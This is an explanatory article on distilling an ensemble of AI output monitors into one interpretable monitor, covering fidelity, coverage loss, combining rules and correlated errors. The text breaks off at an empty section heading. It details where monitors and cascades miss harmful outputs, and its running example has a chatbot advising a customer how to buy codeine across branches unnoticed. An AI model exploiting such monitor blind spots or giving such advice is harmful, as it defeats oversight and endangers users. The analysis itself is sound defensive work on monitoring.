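# Distilling an ensemble of AI monitors into one interpretable monitor

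## What a distilled monitor is and why one would build it

Companies that offer chatbots to the public often use monitors to screen what the chatbots write. A monitor is a model that reads an AI system's output, or the numbers the system computes internally while it writes (its activations), and scores how likely the output is to be harmful or abnormal. An ensemble is a group of monitors, called members, whose scores are combined into one verdict. Distilling the ensemble means training one model to reproduce its verdicts. That model is an interpretable monitor if its complete decision rule is short enough to read and a person can check what each of its inputs means.

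Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot, and three monitors give each of its replies a score between 0 and 1. The first is a small text classifier trained on examples of dangerous language. The second is a guard model, a language model used only to classify text as safe or unsafe. The third is a probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's activations. The service blocks a reply when at least two scores reach 0.5. The chatbot tells a customer how to spread his visits over several branches so that no pharmacist notices how much codeine he buys. The classifier gives this reply 0.12, the guard model 0.81 and the probe 0.44, so the reply goes out. When an auditor later asks why, the engineer can show her the three scores and the two-out-of-three rule. He cannot explain why the probe gave only 0.44, because it adds up thousands of unlabeled activations.

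Real monitors work in much the same way. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes the common pattern, in which the monitor produces a risk score and the operator compares it with a preset threshold. Its examples are OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails.

### The terms

The threshold is the score at which a monitor flags an output, which is 0.5 in the pharmacy example. The combining rule turns the members' scores into one verdict. The rule "flag if at least two of three members flag" let the codeine reply through, while "flag if any member flags" would have stopped it.

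If the pharmacy has 100,000 replies a day and 200 are truly harmful, the base rate, the share of all screened outputs that are truly harmful, is 0.2%. If the ensemble flags 170 of those 200, its recall is 85%. If it also flags 998 of the 99,800 harmless replies, its false positive rate is 1%. Even at that rate, about six of every seven flags are false alarms, because harmless replies far outnumber harmful ones. Lowering a threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but never reduce them, so comparing two monitors' recall means little unless their false positive rates are equal.

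In distillation the ensemble is the teacher and the new model is the student. The transfer set holds the outputs on which the teacher's verdicts train the student, for instance 50,000 old replies from the chatbot's logs. Nobody has to label these replies by hand, since the ensemble supplies the labels. Fidelity is the share of outputs on which student and teacher give the same verdict. With $f$ for the teacher, $g$ for the student and $D$ for the mix of outputs that the monitor will meet,

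$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,g(x) = f(x)\,].$$

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) treats the complement of this quantity as the error that distillation should make small.

Fidelity alone is a misleading measure of a monitor. The pharmacy's ensemble flags 1,168 replies a day, so a student that never flags anything still agrees with it on the other 98,832. That student has a fidelity of 98.8% and a recall of zero. Even a perfect copy would miss the 30 harmful replies that the ensemble misses. The quantity to watch is the coverage loss, meaning the harmful or anomalous outputs that the ensemble flags and the student does not, at the same false positive rate.

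### Three operations that look alike

An engineer who promises the auditor "one readable monitor" could have any of three quite different things in mind.

He could make the combining rule readable and leave the members running. For example, he might replace a neural network that weighs the three scores with the two-out-of-three vote. The auditor could then follow the vote but still couldn't see how each member produces its score, and the company would still pay to run all three.

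He could replace the members with one smaller opaque model. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) does this with a single teacher, Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3. The aim is to reduce cost, since current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need a graphics processor to answer at a usable speed. Such a model doesn't help the auditor, who would have one unexplained score instead of three.

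Or he could replace the members with one interpretable model. Only this replacement counts as distilling an ensemble into an interpretable monitor. For example, the model could be a scorecard, which adds a fixed number of points for each feature a reply has. It might give 3 points to a reply that discusses buying a controlled medicine, 2 points if the reply describes how to avoid the attention of staff, and minus 2 if it sends the customer to a pharmacist, and flag any reply that scores 4 or more. Anyone can work out whether this monitor would flag the codeine reply, and can object to the minus 2.

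Surrogate explanation uses the same training procedure as distillation, in which a readable student learns from an opaque teacher, but the teacher goes on making the decisions and the student only explains them. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) built surrogates of this type for a random forest of 200 decision trees that predicted movements in US unemployment. The surrogate trees matched the forest on 65 to 76% of held-out cases, depending on the variant. In the other cases, the ​tree was explaining a verdict that the forest had not given. Renard and colleagues warn that surrogates can convey "a false sense of simplicity". A distilled monitor avoids this mismatch because it replaces the ensemble and makes the decisions itself, but its verdicts may be worse than the ensemble's.

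### Where the idea came from

Boix-Adserà separates two purposes of distillation, cheaper computation and interpretability, and they have largely separate histories.

Work on distilling models to make them interpretable goes back to the 1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik wanted a description of a neural network that people could understand and that would classify as the network did. Their algorithm, TREPAN, has the network label the training examples, then grows a decision tree by repeatedly expanding the node that accounts for the most cases on which the tree and network still disagree. Before choosing each split, it generates new examples that fit the conditions on the path to that node and has the network label them too, so that the lower branches have enough data. With at most 15 internal nodes, the trees reached fidelities between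 85.7% and 95.9% on four tasks, including heart disease and congressional voting. Their accuracy was 1.4 to 3.0 points below the networks', but on every task it was higher than that of trees trained directly on the data. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by tree size and did not test it with readers.

Leo Breiman and Nong Shang tried in 1996 to build a single decision tree about as accurate as a whole ensemble. They trained this "born-again" tree on artificial examples that the ensemble had labelled. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes how to find the smallest single tree that can replace an ensemble of trees.

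The closest precedent for distilling monitors is Domingos (1998), who wanted a model that was accurate, stable and comprehensible. His teacher was an ensemble built by bagging, which trains many models on random resamples of the same data and combines their predictions by vote. He had the ensemble label a large number of artificial examples, added the original data, and trained an ordinary rule learner on the combined set. Across 26 benchmark datasets, the single rule set kept on average 60% of the accuracy that bagging had gained over one run of the rule learner, and it was typically two to six times as long as an ordinary rule set. The accuracy loss and added length occurred even though the problems were small and tabular and the ensemble's members were themselves readable.

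The work that led to modern practice aimed to save storage and computing time, whether or not anyone could read the resulting model. In *Model compression* (2006), Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil started with ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, which were too large and slow for search engines, handheld computers and hearing aids. They report compressing such ensembles into small, fast models "usually without significant loss in performance". Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who named the procedure distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), also wanted a model that needed less computation to deploy. Their student model learns from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information per example than its verdicts alone. In a speech-recognition test, one network classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, an average of ten networks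 61.1%, and the distilled network 60.8%, so distillation preserved more than 80% of the ensemble's gain.

That 80% and Domingos's 60% come from different tasks, students and ensembles, so the difference between them doesn't show how much a student loses by being readable. Even so, the better-known successes of distillation used opaque students, and their numbers can't be assumed to apply to a scorecard.

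### Reasons to distil, and the reason for doubt

The most obvious reason to distill an ensemble is to save compute. Every member of an ensemble runs on every output, and guards with billions of parameters take a lot of compute. An interpretable monitor can need very little. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 small logical rules simultaneously on a language model's activations and kept 97 to 98% of the model's normal throughput. A small opaque student would also save compute, though, so the savings alone don't justify making the monitor interpretable.

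The main reason to build a distilled monitor is to make auditing easier. An auditor who can read the monitor's complete rule can look for mistakes before any harmful output arrives and work out what would have changed a verdict. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) extracted a decision tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, and reading the tree revealed a causal problem that a physician confirmed. Spanioli and David likewise report that their rules exposed dataset shortcuts, where a monitor relied on accidental patterns created by how the examples were collected.

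The last reason to build a distilled monitor is that it is easier to correct. If the pharmacy's scorecard gives too much credit to replies that mention a pharmacist, the engineer can change one weight and list the logged replies whose verdict flips. With an opaque model, he would have to retrain it and check everything again. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) takes a language model that supervises another system, distils it into a decision tree, and corrects the tree rule by rule. When a rule conflicts with the language model's output, the algorithm splits the rule at the first feature on which the conflicting cases differ. If a path in the tree keeps conflicting with that output, the language model decides those cases instead.

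However, if an ensemble is valuable because its members differ, a single short rule may be the wrong replacement for it. Oza's *Ensemble Data Mining Methods* compares an ensemble to a committee, in which any one member is enough if they all always agree. *From Ensemble Methods to Comprehensible Models* likewise states that combining models works better the more diverse and numerous they are. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* finds that diverse ensembles of monitors beat ensembles of identical copies at checking code from AI agents.

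How serious this is depends on how the members differ. The ten speech networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting points. Averaging such models mostly cancels their individual errors, and a student can plausibly learn the average. The pharmacy's members, however, look at different things. A student that reads only text has no access to what the probe picks up in the activations, and no amount of training data will supply it. Missing those cases will barely lower the student's fidelity. If five of the day's 170 catches are of a kind that only the guard and the probe together can detect, a student that misses all five loses 0.005 percentage points of fidelity.

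The differences between members can also be smaller than their designs suggest. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) finds that text guards and activation probes tend to fail on the same requests, those that state the harm indirectly, and that pairing two monitors rarely improves on the better one. Distilling such an ensemble would lose little diversity. A short rule is also not guaranteed to exist. Boix-Adserà proves that an algorithm can efficiently recover a small decision tree from a network, but the proof assumes that the network already computes such a tree implicitly and represents its intermediate steps in a simple linear way. He notes that arbitrary networks should not be expected to reduce to anything simpler.

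### What has been tested

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to distil an ensemble of language-model output monitors into one interpretable monitor and report the loss by type of harm. The available evidence comes from studies that each cover part of this process. Two of them recover or learn readable rules for language-model classifiers. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns one fine-tuned classifier into a rule over 16 named variables, with an average fidelity of 88.8%. Spanioli and David's rules reach 80.49% mean accuracy with about four features each, but they are learned from labelled examples, without a teacher. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses real language-model completions and trains probes on the verdicts of a teacher, Llama Guard 3.

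| Study | Teacher | Student | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domingos | Ensemble of rule sets | Readable rule set | 26 benchmark datasets |
| Bastani and colleagues | Random forests, among other models | Readable decision tree | Mostly medical and other tabular data |
| *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* | Ten neural networks | Opaque neural network | Speech |
| *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* | One guard model | Small opaque classifiers | Safety classification of text |
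| *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* | One guard model | Activation probes | Language-model completions |
| Gao and colleagues | One fine-tuned classifier | Readable rule | Text classification, including toxicity |
| *Teaching a Tree to Recover* | One language-model supervisor | Readable decision tree | Reports that call for a recovery action |
| Spanioli and David | None | Readable logical rule | 24 classification tasks on one model's activations |

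The studies that use an ensemble as teacher don't cover language-model outputs, and those on language models use one teacher or none. Their separate successes also don't establish that the combination would work. Gao and colleagues' test sets were close to balanced. Always guessing the more common verdict would have matched the classifier only 50 to 57% of the time, so 88.8% agreement is a real achievement there. In the pharmacy, a student that disagreed with the ensemble on 11.2% of replies would disagree 11,200 times a day, when only 200 of the day's replies are harmful.

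## Measuring what the ensemble catches before compressing it

To measure coverage loss, an engineer has to count the ensemble's catches before training the distilled monitor. The engineer also needs to know which members made each catch, because a catch that only one member makes is the easiest to lose.

Suppose the three members of an ensemble each check the same 100 outputs, all of which human reviewers have judged harmful. Members A and B are general guard models, and C is a small classifier for fraud. A catches 80 of the outputs, B catches 78 and C catches 25. A and B together catch 84, so both of them catch 80 + 78 − 84 = 74, and exactly one of them catches another 10. C catches 4 of those 10. All three together catch 95, so C has 11 unique catches, which are outputs that A and B both miss. The remaining 5 outputs get past all three.

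### What the combining rule keeps

The rule "flag if any member flags" keeps all 95 catches, for a recall of 95%, but it also keeps every false alarm. If each member flags 1% of harmless outputs, the ensemble's false positive rate ranges from 1%, if all members flag the same harmless outputs, to 3%, if no two members flag the same one. *JurEE not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) uses a graded form of this rule to screen customers' messages to a bank's chatbot. The system estimates a probability for each of five kinds of unwanted message, such as attempts to attack the chatbot, and takes the highest as its overall score.

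A majority vote flags the 74 outputs that A and B both catch and the 4 that C catches along with one of them. Its recall is 78%, below the 80% that A reaches alone. Its false positive rate can't exceed 1.5%, because two members must wrongly flag the same output, and it falls to about 0.03% if the members' false alarms are independent. The vote misses the 11 outputs that only C catches and the 6 that only A or only B catches. The rule is easy to state, but a decision tree that represents it grows quickly with the number of members.

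A weighted sum multiplies each member's verdict by a weight and flags the output when the total reaches a threshold. If every weight is 1, a threshold of 1 gives "any member flags" and a threshold of 2 gives the majority vote. Other weights give rules in between. If C has a weight of 2, A and B have weights of 1, and the threshold is 2, the ensemble flags whatever C flags and whatever A and B both flag, which catches 89 of the 100. The engineer can fit the weights on labelled outputs or, with weak supervision, estimate them from how the members agree. Weights proportional to recall would be a mistake here because they would give C the least influence.

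With adaptive querying, the service doesn't run every member on every output. The simplest version is a cascade, which starts with the member that needs the least compute and runs a more demanding one only when the first is unsure. More flexible versions choose the next member based on the answers so far. Both save compute, but a harmful output that the first member confidently passes never reaches the others. If A runs first and confidently passes 8 of C's 11 unique catches, the cascade misses those 8. The misses won't show up in the logs either, because C never scored those outputs. To count unique catches, the engineer has to run every member on every test output, even if the live service doesn't.

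| Rule | Harmful outputs caught, of 100 | False positive rate if each member's is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Any member flags | 95 | 1 to 3% |
| C flags, or A and B both flag | 89 | 1 to 2% |
| A alone | 80 | 1% |
| Majority vote | 78 | 0 to 1.5% |

The engineer should match the false positive rates before he prefers one rule to another.

The rule also determines what the student can learn. If the teacher is the majority vote, it labels C's 11 unique catches "harmless" in the transfer set. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would have no coverage loss and still miss all 11. It is safer to count catches against "any member flags" first, and then decide openly which ones to give up.

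### Why C's catches are the likeliest to disappear

Suppose the teacher flags a reply whenever any member does, and the student copies A and B perfectly but misses the catches unique to C. The student keeps 84 of 95 catches, or 88%. At the pharmacy's volume, C's unique catches would come to 22 replies a day, too few to affect fidelity noticeably. Training that rewards agreement would therefore give the student almost no extra reward for getting them right.

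A random transfer set does little to help the student learn C's unique catches. Fifty thousand replies drawn at random from the logs would include about 100 harmful ones, of which A or B would catch 84 and only C would catch 11. A scorecard limited to six features will mostly use them to detect what the 84 have in common. Training on averaged scores also weakens C's signal. If A and B give an output 0.1 and C gives it 0.9, the average is 0.37, and the student learns that the output is probably fine.

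All this is a prediction from arithmetic, not an experimental result. It would be wrong if fraud had one obvious marker that a short rule could easily include.

### How many independent members there are

While C is easy to lose, A and B largely duplicate each other. A misses 20 harmful outputs, B misses 22, and 16 of these are the same outputs, which gives their misses a correlation of 0.70. A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of votes. If $n$ members have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is

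$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The mean of $m$ independent members would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For A and B this is 2 / 1.70, or about 1.2 votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, used as judges. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Kohli measured the correlation between the judges' errors for all 36 pairs of judges and found a mean of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

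The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Adding judges would barely have helped, because with a correlation of 0.391 the formula gives at most 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes, and five judges already provide 1.96. Weighting the judges by their estimated reliability didn't solve the problem either. The methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

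The task was not harm screening, so the 2.18 votes and the 51 shared misses cannot replace a measurement on monitors. Kohli also drew a third of the items from those on which the annotators disagreed most. Some of the shared errors on those items may be defensible readings, although Kohli estimated that shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap. An engineer can easily apply the same formula to monitors, computing it separately for harmful outputs, where errors are misses, and for harmless ones, where errors are false alarms.

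Other work suggests that ensemble members from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. Models from the same company did this more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure has no direct equivalent for monitors with only two possible verdicts, because two monitors that both miss a harmful output always give the same verdict. For an ensemble, the useful measure is how often its members miss the same harmful outputs.

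Cascades assume that an expensive member will be right where a cheap one is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on the scoring of texts such as student essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. Their cheap judge was Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, and the three language models they compared it with cost 29 to 325 times as much. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Cascades that began with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the human labels to choose the thresholds. Scoring against criteria is a different task from harm screening, but the result is a reason to check a cascade's expensive members for unique catches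 before assuming that the student has to preserve them.

### Whether monitors specialise by type of harm

Guard models specialise, and a single guard's catch rate can vary widely between domains. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 generated statements, requests and conversations derived from real safety policies in eight domains. LlamaGuard 4 caught 75.9% of the unsafe cybersecurity examples but 3.8% of those that broke rules drawn from the EU AI Act. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86.0% in finance and 54.6% in code generation.

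High recall in a domain doesn't always mean that a guard is good at it, however. LlamaGuard 2 had the highest recall of all 19 guards in law, at 86.6%, but its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), was only 62.2%. That implies a precision of about 48%, roughly what a guard would achieve by flagging at random, since Kang and colleagues paired unsafe examples with safe ones on the same topics. An engineer who read only the recall figures would protect a member that contributes almost nothing in that domain. Kang and colleagues also scored each guard separately, so their results don't show which harmful examples only one guard catches. Two guards with 50% recall might catch the same half of the harmful examples or opposite halves.

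Combining different guards should help if they miss different things. The study of monitors for AI agents' code found such a benefit, but the evidence on chatbot replies is less clear. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formed all 20 possible groups of three from six small language models and had each group vote on five chatbots' replies to 5,000 prompts. For comparison, three copies of Llama 3.1 8B voted on the same replies. Another language model labeled the replies for harm.

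| Chatbot | Recall, mixed (median of 20 groups) | Recall, three copies | False positive rate, mixed (median) | False positive rate, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the mixed groups had better precision and a lower false positive rate on the two GLM chatbots, but the mixed groups also caught less there. On the two Qwen chatbots, they caught more but raised over twice as many false alarms. The mixed group doesn't do better on both measures in any row, so the results don't establish that mixed groups catch more at the same false positive rate. The results are also a reason for caution about unique catches, because a lone vote often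 reflected one judge's error. The probability of harm rose with every additional vote, most sharply between one vote and two.

An ensemble of specialists may be unnecessary. Nasrabadi compared six small classifiers, one for each category of message, with single models that handled all the categories. The six reached an F1 score of 0.89, a single model of the same size and numerical precision reached 0.88, and a somewhat larger single model reached 0.91. Nasrabadi suggests that one model was enough for the variety in that dataset. The single model was opaque, the messages came from users, and the test set was the bank's own, so the result doesn't show whether a readable rule could do as well on a chatbot's outputs.

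### The ceiling on any combination

A fixed set of members limits every combining rule, however clever. Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, use the word circuit for any procedure that consults one or more classifiers and turns their answers into a decision, so that votes, cascades and adaptive querying all count as circuits. For a text $z$ with true label $Y$, and with $X$ standing for the answers of all the members, they show that the error of any circuit is at least

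$$E_{\min}(z) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{y \in \{0,1\}} P(Y=y \mid z, X)\Bigr].$$

A rule that sees only the three members' verdicts does best by choosing the more probable label for each pattern of verdicts, and it is wrong whenever the less probable label is true. For example, it can't flag the 5 outputs that get past A, B and C without flagging everything else that all three pass. A student that reads the text could in principle avoid this limit, but the ensemble's verdicts wouldn't teach it to flag those 5.

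Tuning for accuracy can discard useful catches when the base rate is low. Suppose that at the pharmacy's volume C alone flags its 22 harmful replies and also 499 harmless ones. Only 4% of these flags are correct, so the most accurate rule based on the verdicts would ignore them all and miss the 22 harmful replies. Khalaf and colleagues tune their circuits for balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless items that pass. By that measure C's lone flags are worth keeping, since they add 11 points to recall and 0.5 points to the false alarm rate.

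The same analysis explains why C matters more than its recall suggests. When a new member joins a pool, the average error falls by at most $\sqrt{I/2}$, where $I$ is the information that the new member's answer gives about the true label beyond what the text and the other members already give. An exact copy of A's verdicts would have 80% recall but add no information. On the four tasks for which Khalaf and colleagues report the comparison, two or three members chosen by added information matched the full pool. An engineer could use the same method to remove redundant members before distilling.

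One of their seven tasks was harm screening, in which seven Gemma and Qwen models judged whether replies to user requests in the BeaverTails dataset were unsafe. Across the seven tasks, the adaptive circuits were more accurate at nearly all budgets than any single model and than existing cascades and routing methods. On BeaverTails, the cheapest model supplied the most information per unit of cost, and the circuit used the expensive models only at the highest budgets. The order in which models entered the circuit as the budget grew had a rank correlation of 0.96 with information per unit of cost, compared with 0.89 for low price alone and 0.21 for accuracy.

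Khalaf and colleagues also put 20 BeaverTails prompts to eight classifiers 100 times each. On any one prompt, the classifiers' answers varied almost independently, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.15. Across prompts, the correlations reached 0.69 because the same prompts tended to be difficult for different classifiers. Repeating a question can therefore average out a model's random variation, but it tends to reinforce the error where most members of the ensemble are wrong.

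### The table to draw up

Before distilling, the engineer should sort the labelled harmful outputs by type of harm and count, for each type, the outputs that only one member catches. The 100 outputs in the example might divide as follows.

| Type of harm | Outputs | Only A | Only B | Only C | Two or more members | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 1 |
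| Medicine misuse | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Fraud | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 78 | 5 |

Replacing "any member flags" with a majority vote lowers overall recall from 95% to 78%, but recall on fraud falls from 90% to 40%. A student that misses the cases only C catches would also have 40% recall on fraud, even though its overall recall would be 84%.

The engineer needs the same table for harmless outputs, because C, the only member to catch 10 of the fraud outputs, may also be the only one to flag hundreds of harmless ones. He also needs enough examples of each type. With only 20 fraud outputs, a 95% confidence interval for the share that C alone catches runs from about 30% to 70%. At a base rate of 0.2%, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 random replies to find 100 harmful ones, so most of the examples will have to come from past incidents and deliberate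 attacks. He should use the 17 outputs that only one member catches to test the student, and leave them out of the transfer set.

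## Choosing the form of the interpretable monitor

Once the engineer knows which catches the rule must keep, he has to choose its form. The choice matters because the same rule can take one line in one form and hundreds in another.

The scorecard is one of four common forms. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a verdict. A rule list puts "if" rules in a fixed order, and the first one that applies determines the verdict. A Boolean circuit combines yes/no features using AND, OR, NOT and XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true).

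The three features in the pharmacy's scorecard are talk of buying a controlled medicine (M), advice on avoiding the attention of staff (E) and a referral to a pharmacist (P). Only a reply with M and E but not P reaches the threshold, so the same monitor looks like this in the four forms:

| Form | The monitor |
|---|---|
| Scorecard | Flag if 3M + 2E − 2P ≥ 4 |
| Decision tree | Test M: if no, pass. If yes, test E: if no, pass. If yes, test P: if yes, pass; if no, flag |
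| Rule list | If P, pass. Otherwise, if M and E, flag. Otherwise, pass |
| Boolean circuit | M AND E AND NOT P |

Swapping the points for M and E would not change any verdict, which is much easier to see from the circuit than from the scorecard. An auditor who read only the scorecard might conclude that M counts for more than E.

### What each form can state briefly

With three features, every form is short. The differences appear when a rule has to combine many features or many members' verdicts.

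A decision tree needs at least $n+1$ leaves to represent the rule "flag if any of $n$ members flags". A tree with exactly $n+1$ leaves can test the members one after another, flag as soon as one of them flags, and pass if none does. Any tree for this rule must test every member before it passes an output, since an untested member might have flagged. The path to "pass" therefore contains $n$ tests, and the other answer to each test leads to at least one more leaf.

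A majority vote takes far more leaves. Let $n = 2k-1$, so that $k$ flags make a majority. The smallest tree then has exactly

$$2\binom{n}{k}$$

leaves, where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ members out of $n$. To see why, suppose that exactly $k$ members flag an output. If any of them changed its verdict, the majority would be gone, so the tree must test all $k$ before it can flag. Now suppose that a different set of $k$ members led to the same leaf. The path to that leaf contains a "flag" answer from every member of the original set, so all of them would have to be in the new set too. Both sets have $k$ members, so they would be identical. Each smallest winning set therefore needs its own "flag" leaf. By the same argument, each set of $k$ members that do not flag needs its own "pass" leaf. A tree that tests the members in a fixed order and stops once $k$ of them agree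 has exactly this many leaves.

The formula gives 6 leaves for three members, 20 for five and 252 for nine. A list of "flag" rules with a final "otherwise, pass" needs 126 rules for nine members, one for each set of five. A scorecard needs only one line, which gives a point for each flag and sets a threshold of 5. A circuit can count the flags with the adders used in computer chips, which takes 32 two-input gates for nine members. Few people would find 32 gates of binary addition easier to read than "at least five of nine", so a small rule isn't always easy to read.

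Scorecards have a blind spot of their own. Suppose the pharmacy wants to send a reply to a human reviewer when exactly one of the guard model and the probe flags it. With weights $a$ and $b$ and a threshold $t$, the scorecard would need

$$a \ge t, \qquad b \ge t, \qquad 0 < t, \qquad a+b < t.$$

The first two conditions give $a+b \ge 2t$, which is more than $t$ because $t$ is positive, so no weights work. More generally, a feature with a fixed weight always moves the total in the same direction, so a scorecard can't count it as a sign of harm in one context and as reassurance in another. The engineer can fix this by adding a feature for the combination, here "both flag" with a weight of minus 2, but six features already have 15 pairs to consider.

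| Rule | Decision tree | List of "flag" rules | Scorecard | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of nine members flags | 10 leaves | 9 rules and a default | One line | 8 gates |
| At least five of nine flag | 252 leaves | 126 rules and a default | One line | 32 gates |
| Exactly one of two flags | 4 leaves | 2 rules and a default | Impossible without an added feature | 1 gate |

A scorecard suits cases where weak signs of harm add up, and a tree or rule list suits cases where the topic of a reply determines what to look for next. The engineer can also convert a scorecard with whole-number weights into a circuit later. Spanioli and David, whose circuits take activation features as input, do this with chip-design software, and the resulting circuit gives exactly the same verdicts as the scorecard.

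### Converting a forest into one tree

If the ensemble is a random forest, a set of decision trees built by bagging, the engineer can replace it with a single tree that gives the same verdict on every possible input. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* presents a method for finding the smallest such tree.

The algorithm begins by collecting every threshold that any tree in the forest uses. Together, these thresholds cut the space of inputs into boxes, called cells, and the forest's verdict can't change inside a cell. The algorithm then looks at regions, which are rectangular blocks of cells. If all cells in a region have the same verdict, a single leaf covers it. Otherwise, the algorithm tries every threshold that crosses the region and keeps the one that leaves the shallowest tree. With $\Phi(R)$ for the smallest possible depth on region $R$,

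$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{splits of } R}\bigl[\,1 + \max\bigl(\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\, \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\bigr)\bigr].$$

The same smaller regions recur, so the algorithm stores the answer for each one and reuses it, a technique called dynamic programming. The algorithm also saves work by using binary search on each feature's thresholds, which is possible because a region needs a tree at least as deep as any part of it does.

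The difficulty is the number of regions. Each yes/no feature triples it, because a region can fix the feature at yes, fix it at no or leave it open. Six features give 64 cells and 729 regions, which is easy to handle. Twenty features give about a million cells and 3.5 billion regions.

Better programming is unlikely to remove this growth, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the case. The proof takes a logical formula made of $k$ clauses, builds one small tree for each clause, and adds $k-1$ trees that always vote "false". The forest can then vote "true" only if all $k$ clauses are true. If the smallest equivalent tree is a single "false" leaf, the formula has no solution, so finding that tree settles whether the formula has a solution, which is already known to be a hard problem. Even checking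 that a proposed tree matches the forest on every input is NP-hard.

A forest can be turned into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. The single tree need be no deeper than the sum of the original depths. For some forests, including one that amounts to "flag if any condition holds", no shallower tree exists. The number of leaves is at most $m^T$ for $T$ trees with up to $m$ leaves each (*Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, 2024), so ten trees with eight leaves each could produce a tree with about a billion leaves.

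Real forests came out much smaller. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* tested forests of ten trees, each with a depth of at most three, on six tabular datasets with 7 to 17 features. The exact trees had an average depth of 9.3, compared with a worst case of 30, but they varied widely in size:

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 |
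| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 53.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 32.8 |

These trees have the smallest possible depth. When the algorithm minimised leaves instead, the average fell to 227.1, which is still too large to read comfortably. *PACE* (2026), a later study of ensemble compression, likewise warns that an exact tree "may remain significantly large in practice".

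Pruning made the trees readable by removing every split that had no training example on one of its sides. Average accuracy on held-out data barely changed, from 80.4% to 80.3%. This is less reassuring for a monitor, because pruning gives up the guarantee where training data is missing, and a new type of harmful output is likely to fall there. Held-out data from the same source contains few such cases, so the loss would have little effect on measured accuracy.

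Work on shrinking forests without merging their trees faces the same trade-off. The method in *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) removes superfluous trees and reweights the rest so that no verdict changes on any input. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) guarantees identical verdicts only in a region that contains at least a chosen share of future inputs. In its two-dimensional illustration, the full guarantee reduced 30 trees to 11, and the restricted one reduced them to 4. If the pharmacy used such a method with a share of 99%, about 1,000 of its 100,000 daily replies could fall outside the region, and these could include all 200 harmful replies.

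### Why exact conversion stops at text

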